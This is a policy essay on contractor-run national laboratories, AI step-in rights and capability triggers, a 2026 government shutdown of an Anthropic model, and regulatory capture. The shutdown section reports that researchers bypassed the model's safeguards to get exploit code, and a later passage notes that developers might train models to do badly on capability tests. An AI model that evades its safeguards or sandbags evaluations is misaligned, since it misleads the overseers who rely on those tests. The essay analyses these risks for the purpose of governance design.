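A government that wants to own its AI research can build a laboratory and pay a private organization to run it. The US government has done this since the Manhattan Project, and contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and computers, and the contractor can hire scientists without following civil service pay scales.

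### Site ownership and sponsorship

In a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory, the government owns the site and a contractor employs the staff. A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) does research for a government sponsor under special rules, regardless of who owns the site. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, is both. The think tank RAND runs FFRDCs from its own offices, so they are not GOCO laboratories. The Pantex plant in Texas, where a contractor assembles warheads on government land, is a GOCO site but not an FFRDC.

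The main rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. Each center has a sponsor, the agency that funds it and is responsible for its use. The center gets more access than an ordinary contractor to officials, facilities and data, including other companies' confidential information. In return, it must be independent, avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It may work for other agencies when no private firm can do the job, but it may not use this access to compete with private companies.

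The regulation encourages long relationships because continuity attracts good staff. An agreement can last at most five years at a time, and before extending it the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, as SamSearch's *Reviewing FFRDC’s* explains. But an agency that has depended on a center for decades is unlikely to conclude that it no longer needs the center.

### How Los Alamos works

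The Energy Department owns the Los Alamos site, which covers almost 40 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, oversees the laboratory, and a company called Triad National Security runs it. Triad belongs to the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. The laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026) lists a budget of $5.28 billion and 16,487 employees, who earned $2.04 billion.

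Congress provides the money and NNSA sets the program. Each year NNSA gives Triad a list of goals, and Triad decides how to organize the work and whom to hire. The government reimburses Triad's approved costs and adds a fee, which is Triad's profit. Part of the fee is fixed, and the rest depends on a yearly grade. Under NNSA's *FY 2023 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*, a government official alone decides the amount, though Triad may ask for a meeting.

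In *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, Robbins (2024) gave Triad 91 percent of the fee at risk. The table compares the amounts with the laboratory's fiscal 2024 budget.

| Fiscal 2024 | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory budget | $5.24 billion | 100% |
| Fixed fee | $25.1 million | 0.48% |
| Fee at risk | $27.8 million | 0.53% |
| At-risk fee that Triad earned | $25.4 million | 0.48% |
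| At-risk fee that Triad lost | $2.5 million | 0.05% |

Triad therefore lost about 5 cents for every $100 in the budget. The at-risk fee was still more than half of its possible profit, which gave its owners some reason to care about the grade. But the grades hardly vary. In fiscal 2025, the contractors at NNSA's eight main sites all earned between 89 and 92 percent for their general work, according to the fee letters and Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

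NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) shows that Triad earned 89 percent of its $28.5 million at-risk fee. NNSA praised Triad for meeting its targets for plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, but found that many high-priority construction projects were late and over budget. It awarded 75 percent of the fee for construction and infrastructure, so Triad lost about $1.1 million. A $100 million overrun on a single project would cost taxpayers more than 90 times what Triad lost.

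NNSA can be tougher about a specific project. NNSA's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2026) gave the contractor at Savannah River in South Carolina a grade of 39 percent for its work on a plutonium plant and 40 percent of the available incentive fee. A contract for an AI laboratory should likewise tie much of the fee to results that officials can check, such as reporting every security incident within a day.

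The government bears most of the liability. It indemnifies its contractors for nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The Energy Department's standard clauses also cover most other claims that exceed the contractor's insurance, unless senior managers acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct. Few universities would run a plutonium plant without such protection, but with it the contractor risks little beyond its fee, its reputation and the contract.

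In February 2014 a drum of radioactive waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository because workers had packed it with an organic cat litter that reacted with the waste. The repository closed for almost three years. NNSA cut the laboratory contractor's fee for that year by about 90 percent, or roughly $57 million, and later put the contract up for competition. But the contractor, Los Alamos National Security, ran the laboratory until November 1, 2018, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Most of the staff then moved to the successor contractor, Triad. The University of California, which has helped run Los Alamos since 1943, was an owner of the old contractor and is now an owner of Triad.

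### Why auditors call these contracts high risk

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the Energy Department's contract management on its first High-Risk List in 1990. The department spends most of its budget through contractors, and GAO found that the department did not oversee them well enough to prevent waste. Large projects repeatedly cost more and took longer than planned.

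The problem has continued at NNSA. Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), a group critical of nuclear weapons production, reports GAO's finding that the combined delays on NNSA's construction projects grew from 9 years to 30 in three years. The causes included poor management by contractors and subcontractors, as well as inflation. In July 2026, GAO urged NNSA to fully analyze its workforce needs (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Urges NNSA to Assess Workforce Needs, Update ST&E Facility Investment Plans*).

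Contractor-run laboratories can avoid these problems. GAO removed the Department of Energy's Office of Science from its High-Risk List in 2009, although contractors run all ten of the office's laboratories. Private companies also struggle with nuclear construction, so the contract form explains only part of the delays. How well the sponsor manages its projects seems to matter at least as much.

The Department of Energy is trying to reduce paperwork. Edwards (2026), in *DOE Updates National Lab Operating Directives*, reported in August that it had revised its rules to streamline oversight. This could help if it removes duplicate approvals, since officials do not necessarily learn more about a project from extra forms. It would be harmful if it also reduced the number of officials who understand the work.

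### The Genesis Mission

The national laboratories already work closely with AI developers. In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers there and at two other weapons laboratories (Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025)). Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. NNSA reports that the laboratories now regularly use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications.

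President Trump launched a much larger program, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes a platform that will combine federal supercomputers and scientific data to run AI experiments. The goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research spending within a decade (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025). The program has 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

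In August 2026 the department also began a project with companies, laboratories and universities to build scientific models and publish their weights (DeepTech, *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型*, 2026). Genesis is developing some models of its own, but its purpose is to speed up science. It does not give the department control over frontier developers.

The program depends heavily on those developers and their suppliers. In October, 11 companies promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The total is about eight times the $293 million the department offered in its main competition for research teams, which required large teams to include a company. The donations save public money, but a laboratory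 that relied on free credits from OpenAI might hesitate to publish a damaging report on OpenAI's models.

Genesis may also compete with other science for public money. Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, has denied reports that the department is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### A public laboratory that trains frontier models

Two proposals from 2024 would go further than Genesis, but Congress has adopted neither. A Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for AI research at the Energy Department, and a congressional commission on China recommended a program to build AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project.

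A laboratory that trained frontier models would need far more chips than Los Alamos has. Its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 chips and, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second from each, would take about three years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Solstice, a 100,000-chip machine that the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced for Argonne National Laboratory in 2025, could do so in about a month if nobody else used it. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.75 billion, or a third of Los Alamos's budget. A national program could afford that, but the laboratory would have to compete for supply with the leading companies, which keep buying more chips. Two new supercomputers planned for Los Alamos will also use Nvidia's chips, according to NNSA (2026).

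Hiring would be harder. The average salary at Los Alamos is about $124,000, while leading AI researchers earn many times that. A contractor can pay more than the civil service, but federal law caps the pay it can bill to the government at well under $1 million per employee. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists they need, but a frontier laboratory would need many exceptions. Classified work would also exclude most foreign citizens and force recruits to wait months for clearance.

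Public budgeting adds further delay. The department requests money long before it can spend it, and a laboratory that had to wait a year for new chips could fall several models behind. The laboratory could not easily fund itself either, because the FFRDC rules would prevent it from using its privileged access to sell models that compete with private ones.

The government could own the resulting weights, but the contract would have to say so explicitly. Federal rules often let universities and other contractors keep the patents on their inventions and give the government a free license. Those rules were not written for model weights, so if the contract left ownership open, the contractor might claim the laboratory's most valuable product. Given these obstacles, a training laboratory makes the most sense for models that private companies won't build, such as those that need classified weapons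 data.

### A laboratory that tests models and a site that hosts developers

The national laboratories are better suited to testing and securing models than to training them. A testing laboratory needs only enough chips to run and attack finished models. It could also draw on weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's answer about a bomb is dangerous. Los Alamos has already worked with OpenAI on safety, and in 2025 NNSA and Anthropic developed a classifier that detects worrying nuclear questions.

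Such a laboratory could employ many more specialists than CAISI, but it would have no more power to block a release unless Congress granted that power. Its findings should belong to the government, and each developer should still own its weights and trade secrets. The clause at 48 C.F.R. § 970.5235-1 would help persuade companies to share them, because it bars the contractor from using privileged information to compete with the private sector. But an industrial firm may run an FFRDC, so the contract should exclude AI developers, their large investors and their chip suppliers from running the laboratory. It should also ban donations from companies whose models the laboratory tests.

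A government can also provide a secure site and let private developers bring their own chips and staff. In July 2025 the Energy Department selected four of its sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge, for private AI data centers. A contractor could manage the guards, power supply and shared networks while developers kept their own pay scales and trained models at their own pace. Developers would also expect to keep the model weights. There is a precedent at the department's scientific facilities, where companies that pay the full cost of use can keep their results private, while researchers who use the facilities for free must publish.

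This arrangement protects better against theft than against reckless development, because guards can stop a spy from carrying away a disk but can't tell whether a model is safe to release. The lease would have to give inspectors access to training logs, and the developer would have to agree to this before installing its chips. Developers should also have separate buildings and networks, since one break-in could otherwise expose the weights of several leading models.

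### What goes wrong inside a contractor-run laboratory

The sponsor often knows less than the contractor. NNSA expects Triad to find and fix its own problems through an internal assurance system, but in 2025 NNSA found that it could not consistently rely on that system. Triad was also late in telling NNSA's local staff about drone incursions and some environmental releases. At an AI laboratory, officials might have to judge the safety of a training run from reports written by the people who want to start it.

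A sponsor needs its own researchers, with direct access to the laboratory's logs and the right to run tests. A second AI laboratory would also help, provided that a different organization ran it, because the two could review each other's work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore do this for nuclear weapons, which gives NNSA an expert opinion from outside the contractor that did the work.

These contracts are also hard to end. Triad's contract runs until October 2028 because NNSA exercised every option to extend it, according to GovConWire. The University of Chicago has run Argonne since 1946, and its subsidiary started another five-year contract in October (Bennet 2026, *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory*). Continuity can reflect good work, but it also leaves few other organizations with the experience to make a convincing bid.

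Replacing the contractor could be riskier at an AI laboratory than at Los Alamos. A plutonium chemist has few other possible employers, while an AI researcher who disliked the new managers could join a private company within weeks. The government should therefore own the code, training records and weights, and guarantee that staff keep their pay and positions through the change. It should also start looking for other bidders at least two years before the contract ends, so that the current operator doesn't win an extension just because there is too little time to replace it.

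Finally, a laboratory's mission can grow where the public can't see it. The government founded Los Alamos to build the first atomic bombs. Nuclear Watch New Mexico puts the laboratory's fiscal 2027 budget request at about $7 billion, a third more than its 2025 budget, with 86 percent for nuclear weapons. It also estimates that the laboratory does $225 million of work a year for other agencies, including the FBI and the CIA. The budget totals are public, but much of the work is classified. The group had to sue NNSA to get the laboratories' yearly evaluations published, and they are still partly redacted.

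An AI testing laboratory would face strong pressure to take on offensive cyber work, because people who can find flaws in a power grid's software also know how to exploit them. If an intelligence agency could ask the laboratory to keep such flaws secret and use them, developers would have good reason to stop sharing their models. Congress should list the laboratory's permitted missions in law, keep offensive cyber work at a separate institution, and require public spending totals for each mission. A new classified mission should need approval from both its sponsor and the congressional committees that oversee the laboratory.

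## Writing step-in rights and capability triggers

A step-in right lets a government take over specified operations of a private laboratory in an emergency without owning it. The right is agreed or legislated in advance and can be used when a stated event occurs. For AI, that event could be the theft of a model's weights or a capability trigger, which is a measured model ability that activates stronger duties or state powers. The United States has no step-in law for AI, so officials who feared Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026 used export controls instead.

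### Step-in rights in finance and utilities

Banks often hold step-in rights when they lend to a company that exists only to build and run one asset, such as a toll road. The road's income repays the loan, so the banks could lose most of their money if the company performed badly and the public authority canceled its contract. The banks therefore sign an agreement directly with the authority. Before canceling, the authority must notify the banks and give them a set period to appoint someone to run the project and fix the problem. The banks can then hand the project back or transfer it to another company.

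In contracts for hospitals, schools and roads, British public authorities often have their own step-in right, which they can use if there is a serious risk to health or safety. The authority has to state which services it will take over, why, and for how long. If the contractor was not at fault, the authority keeps paying it as if it were still doing the work, which discourages unnecessary intervention. Otherwise, the authority deducts its own costs from the payments.

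Britain can put failing utilities into special administration. A minister, or the regulator with the minister's consent, asks a court to appoint an administrator, who runs the company in place of its directors until it recovers or a new owner takes over. A water company can enter special administration for seriously breaking its legal duties, even if it can still pay its debts. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, administrators used government money to keep supplying its customers until Octopus Energy took on those customers 13 months later.

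An AI law could copy the court's role and the duty to keep the service running. But most of a water company's value is in pipes and pumps, while much of an AI developer's value is in researchers who can leave.

### The clauses, in drafting order

Drafters should settle the clauses of an AI step-in law in this order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones:

1. Trigger: an event that outsiders can check afterwards, such as the theft of weights. "A threat to national security" is too vague, because officials could apply it to almost any strong model.
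2. Certifier: a named technical body that gains nothing from the result. The official who will use the power should not also decide whether the trigger has occurred.
3. First response: the mildest step that would contain the danger, with a deadline. De Mooy proposes a closed list of outcomes for model reviews, from release to restriction under a named law, and a step-in law could use a similar list.
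4. Scope: the models, data centers and staff that the order covers. An order to secure the weights should not let officials set prices or read customers' conversations.
5. Compensation: payment for whatever the state uses, and for losses if the alarm proves false. The developer should pay to fix a danger it created.
6. Appeal: a hearing within days, before a judge who can see classified evidence. The order should normally stay in force until then.
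7. Handback: the conditions for ending control, a date on which it ends anyway, and a duty to delete the state's copies of the weights.

The US Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts often hold that a safety restriction is not a taking. The statute should therefore set the compensation rule itself.

### Existing American powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct some private production for national defense. Under Title I, the president can order a company to perform government contracts before its other work, which Lawfare calls queue-jumping. If an AI developer were short of chips, the military's requests would come first. The president can also direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. These powers fit an order for more use of an existing model fairly well, but they fit an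 order to retrain the model without its safeguards poorly, because the company does not sell such a model.

An allocation order can work quickly. In March 2026 the Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable to prioritize moving oil through a California pipeline. Within days the pipeline was carrying oil for the first time in over a decade, according to the Roosevelt Institute (2026). California sued Sable for trespassing on state property, and Sable asked a federal court to rule that the order exempted it from state law. Sable seems to have welcomed the order, so the case is weak evidence that the act would work against an unwilling developer.

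The president can control a material's distribution only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would also limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

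Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but President Trump invoked the act again on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). A plan for AI emergencies still should not depend on the act alone because, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes, it lapsed in October and November 2025.

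The Defense Production Act does not let the president run a company. President Harry Truman tried to do so without a statute in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he lacked the power. Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize plants in labor disputes in 1947. The act then allowed the president to requisition property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions. Congress let that power expire in 1953, so a president who seized an AI developer today would have even less legal support than Truman had.

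A 1948 law still lets the president take over a company's plant, in return for fair payment, if the company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. The law covers "articles or materials," and a court might not count access to a model as either.

Emergency laws have similar gaps. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, a president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The act does not let officials run an American company, and it exempts "informational materials," which might include a model's output, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Under the Communications Act, a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war can take control of wire communication facilities, but it is unclear whether a data center would count as one.

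Two proposals in Congress mention nationalization, though neither would authorize it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Energy Department. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures." The Cairo Review quotes the same phrase from a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning. Studying the options in advance is sensible, but it would not give anyone the legal authority to act in an emergency.

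### The Fable 5 shutdown

Officials already distrusted Anthropic when it released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The company had given them a list of 111 organizations that would get Mythos, a similar model with fewer safeguards, and had then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the release. Yet a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified officials of the release several times and the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

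Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

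The administration had the NSA review Amazon's findings and decided that the evidence was sufficient, according to Digital Today. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but a source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes, and did not explain the threat. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and refused, and Bessent told him he was making the wrong decision.

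At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks said that the bypass made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the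 company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but the administration did not publish evidence that would settle the question.

The order's legal basis was doubtful too. The Commerce Department regularly sends letters telling one company it needs a license, but these letters usually concern specific foreign customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, yet his order covered all foreign nationals. The Harvard Law Review essay also casts doubt on whether using a model counts as exporting it, since the user never receives the weights or source code.

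The government's best reply is that some outputs, such as attack code, could themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds this arguable but adds that the government could justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

It is still unclear who judged the model to be dangerous. Bessent led the response and Lutnick issued the order. In July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When lawmakers pressed him on whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But CAISI's evaluations reportedly had little influence. Kessler also said there had been no interagency review, because this kind of letter does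 not require one.

To end the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Officials approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations on June 26, and Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored access on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or "should circumstances change." The firm represented Legion LegalTech, which had sued over the controls but dropped its case once access returned, leaving the legal questions undecided.

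The table compares the order with the seven clauses.

| Clause | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|
| Trigger | No published standard. Weaker models could reproduce the finding, so it would probably have failed a test of added danger. |
| Certifier | Unclear. Officials have credited both the NSA and CAISI. |
| First response | Officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal first, but 90 minutes was too short to build a fix. |
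| Scope | Only two models, but every foreign national, which in practice meant every user. |
| Compensation | None reported for Anthropic or its customers. |
| Appeal | None in the letter that lifted the controls. A lawsuit would probably have outlasted the shutdown. |
| Handback | Fairly quick, but with no criteria set in advance and no hearing before the controls can return. |

A short pause was defensible because officials had a report from a credible company about a model with dangerous hacking skills, and they could restore access later. But Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same flaws, and CAISI could probably have checked that claim within days. A good law would then have ended the shutdown unless the government showed why the claim was wrong.

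### An escalation ladder

A step-in law should let the state use stronger powers only as the evidence gets stronger. The table outlines four levels, with time limits that lawmakers could adjust.

| Rung | Trigger | State power | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A training run passes a compute threshold, or a serious incident occurs | Demand test results, security plans and incident records | When the developer retires the model |
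| Restricted release | A model fails one capability test, or testers reproduce a serious bypass | Limit the model to approved users | After 14 days, unless a second test confirms the danger |
| Supervised operation | A second, independent test confirms the danger, or someone steals the weights | Station inspectors inside and approve major training runs and releases | When testers accept the fix, or after 60 days unless a court extends it |
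| Temporary control | Catastrophic harm is imminent, and the developer cannot or will not follow the supervisors' orders | Have a court-appointed administrator run the named systems | After 90 days, unless Congress extends it |

Fable 5 would have reached the second rung at most. Approved users, including those who defend banks and power grids, could have kept using the model while testers checked Amazon's report.

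A compute threshold is only a rough screen, so it suits the first rung, where crossing it leads only to paperwork and tests.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, though the result depends on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities. It also matters what the model adds to existing tools. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a bypass on four criteria:

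- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
- how easily others can find it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same. The scale is useful, but developers have an interest in low scores, so a public body should set the level that triggers state action.

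A security breach may be harder to dispute than a test score because logs can record it clearly. But a breach proves only that someone got in, and a stolen model may do little harm if it is weak. Supervision after a theft can prevent another one, though it won't recover the stolen copy. An incident in which a model has hurt people is the strongest evidence of danger, but intervening then is too late to protect those victims. A near miss would be a better trigger if developers reported it honestly.

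The Cairo Review predicts that four developments will push Washington toward deeper control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The last two are plausible as predictions but would make bad legal triggers, because neither military reliance on a developer nor a foreign rival's success makes that developer dangerous.

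### How often an alarm is right

Suppose that 4 of 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average it gives 3.6 true alarms (90 percent of 4) and 4.8 false ones (5 percent of 96), so only 43 percent of its alarms are right. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are far more safe models than dangerous ones.

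A second test makes alarms much more reliable. If an independent test with the same accuracy checks the flagged models, it flags 3.24 of the dangerous ones again and only 0.24 of the safe ones, so about 93 percent of confirmed alarms are right. But the two tests together miss 0.76 dangerous models, compared with 0.4 for the first test alone. A second test that uses similar questions will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

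After a single alarm, the state should therefore take only steps it can reverse. If a two-week restriction costs a developer $50 million, the 4.8 false alarms per 100 models would cost $240 million, which a government could afford to compensate. A mistaken takeover could drive away a company's researchers, and money might not bring them back. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, so a flagged developer should have to wait for the second result before publishing them.

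These numbers depend on how common dangerous models are. If 20 of the 100 were dangerous, 82 percent of single alarms would be right, and a stronger first response would be easier to justify.

### How developers and officials might respond

A developer that expects a test to trigger restrictions may avoid looking for dangerous abilities or train the model to do badly on the test. The law should set the penalty for concealment higher than the cost of the restrictions, and impose no fine on a developer that promptly reports a problem. Testers should also be able to compare the model's scores with the developer's internal results.

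Outside reports also create incentives. Herrera and Nolan heard from an Amazon engineer that colleagues joked about their company having "snitched" on Anthropic. A company that values its partners may keep quiet next time, while a less friendly one may learn that it can get a competitor's best model taken offline with a phone call. Reports should go to the certifier and the developer at the same time, and the state should not act until testers have reproduced the finding.

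Companies may also keep training runs just below a compute threshold, or rush to release a model before stricter rules apply. Capability tests should therefore cover some models just below the threshold, as well as major updates to older models. If the rules also apply to models already on the market, a developer gains little by rushing.

Staff may leave if the state takes too much control. Rozenshtein warned that controls on Fable's weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the model. A takeover would be worse, because an administrator who does not understand the model would depend on staff who could resign immediately. The law should protect staff pay, let staff of any nationality keep working once they pass a security check, and leave the company's managers in charge of everything outside the step-in order.

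Finally, temporary control may never end. Officials have a reason to keep a model, because they will be blamed if they return it and it causes harm, while few people will notice if they keep it for another month. Fannie Mae's conservatorship has lasted 18 years, and presidents have kept Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran in force for more than 45 years. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) would do better by limiting a president's control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, plus at most 180 days if the president reports to Congress that the extension is essential. An AI law should use much shorter periods and require the administrator to publish a handback plan within the first 30 days.

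## Preventing regulatory capture

Licenses, tests and emergency powers protect the public only if officials use them to serve the public rather than the companies they oversee. In AI policy, people on all sides accuse each other of regulatory capture but rarely prove it. A stricter definition makes the accusation easier to check, and knowing how capture happens helps in choosing a safeguard.

### A test for capture

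Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, count a shift in regulation toward the industry as capture only if it is repeated and comes about "by the intent and action of the industry itself." They ask anyone who alleges it to show three things:

- a standard for the public interest that others could challenge with evidence
- a shift in policy away from that standard and toward the industry's interests
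- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining it by the purposes that Congress has written into law. That works poorly for frontier AI because Congress has passed so little legislation on it, which is a good reason for a licensing law to state its purpose precisely.

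Under this test, it isn't capture when officials accept a developer's argument because the evidence supports it, since policy hasn't moved away from the public interest. A bad decision made through incompetence isn't capture either, because the industry didn't cause it. Lobbying is legitimate when it gives officials accurate information or leads to a better rule, but lawful lobbying can still produce capture if it causes a harmful shift in policy.

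CAISI's silence about American models may well harm the public, but nobody has shown that a developer asked for it. Fannie Mae's effort to get its regulator investigated and the regulator's funding cut is much better evidence of capture, because it shows both intent and action. David Sacks's charge of capture against Amodei's plan is premature because Congress has not adopted it.

The economist George Stigler, who made capture theory famous in 1971, used a looser standard, arguing that researchers should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss object that almost every regulation benefits somebody, so researchers who look for winners will nearly always find some. By Stigler's method, a safety rule that Anthropic could afford to follow more easily than a start-up could might count as capture even if it saved thousands of lives.

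Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a licensing law would be worth $10 billion a year to the public if officials enforced it properly. If industry pressure reduces that to $6 billion, the capture is weak and the law is worth repairing. If the law costs the public more than the public gains from it, the capture is strong, and Congress should replace or repeal it.

### Five ways it happens

Stigler argued that capture occurs because regulation often has concentrated benefits and widely shared costs. Suppose a weaker safety rule saves one developer $100 million a year and costs the public the same amount, or about 30 cents per American. The developer would spend $5 million on lobbyists to get the rule, but few citizens would give up an afternoon to oppose it.

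In Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's 1991 model of regulatory capture, Congress relies on an agency to learn a company's true costs. The agency sometimes finds that the costs are low, which would justify a lower price, but it can tell Congress that it found nothing. The company will pay for that silence, perhaps with future jobs, up to the amount it would lose if the agency told the truth. Congress can respond by rewarding the agency for revealing what it knows, or by making the company's profits depend less on the agency's report. An AI tester who finds a dangerous ability is in a similar position. If disclosure would cost the developer $50 million, the developer would gain by offering the tester a $2 million job in exchange for silence.

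Even without an explicit deal, officials may avoid offending companies they hope to join. Officials who spend their days with a company's engineers may also gradually adopt their outlook, coming to admire them and treat outside critics as amateurs.

Shared national-security aims are especially important for AI. In June 2025 the Army announced that it would commission four technology executives, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's head of product, as lieutenant colonels in its reserve, according to Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025). Officials who see a developer as an ally against China may regard a delay to its next model as a loss for the country. They may be right, so an outsider needs to see their reasoning.

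| Mechanism | Sign an outsider could observe | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated benefits | A late exemption copies the wording of the few companies that requested it | They found a real drafting error |
| Control of information | The agency approves a model using only the developer's test results | Other evidence had already settled the question |
| Career movement | An official favors one company more than colleagues do, then joins it | The official handled the company's easiest cases |
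| Shared outlook | The agency adopts the industry's safety measures and ignores outside criticism | Those measures are the best available |
| Shared security aims | Officials waive a test because of China but never estimate what a delay would cost | A classified assessment supports the waiver |

None of these signs is proof by itself, but each tells a journalist or congressional investigator which records to ask for.

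### The evidence from AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the most detailed study of how these mechanisms work in American AI policy. The team held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, researchers, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organizations. The team did not contact anyone who was working for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

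Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies do this partly by arguing that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and the withholding or selective release of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations an important influence at the time.

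Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so they would often disagree about whether a given policy served the public. The sample was small and not random, and the counts reflect what the experts noticed rather than how much each method of influence changed policy.

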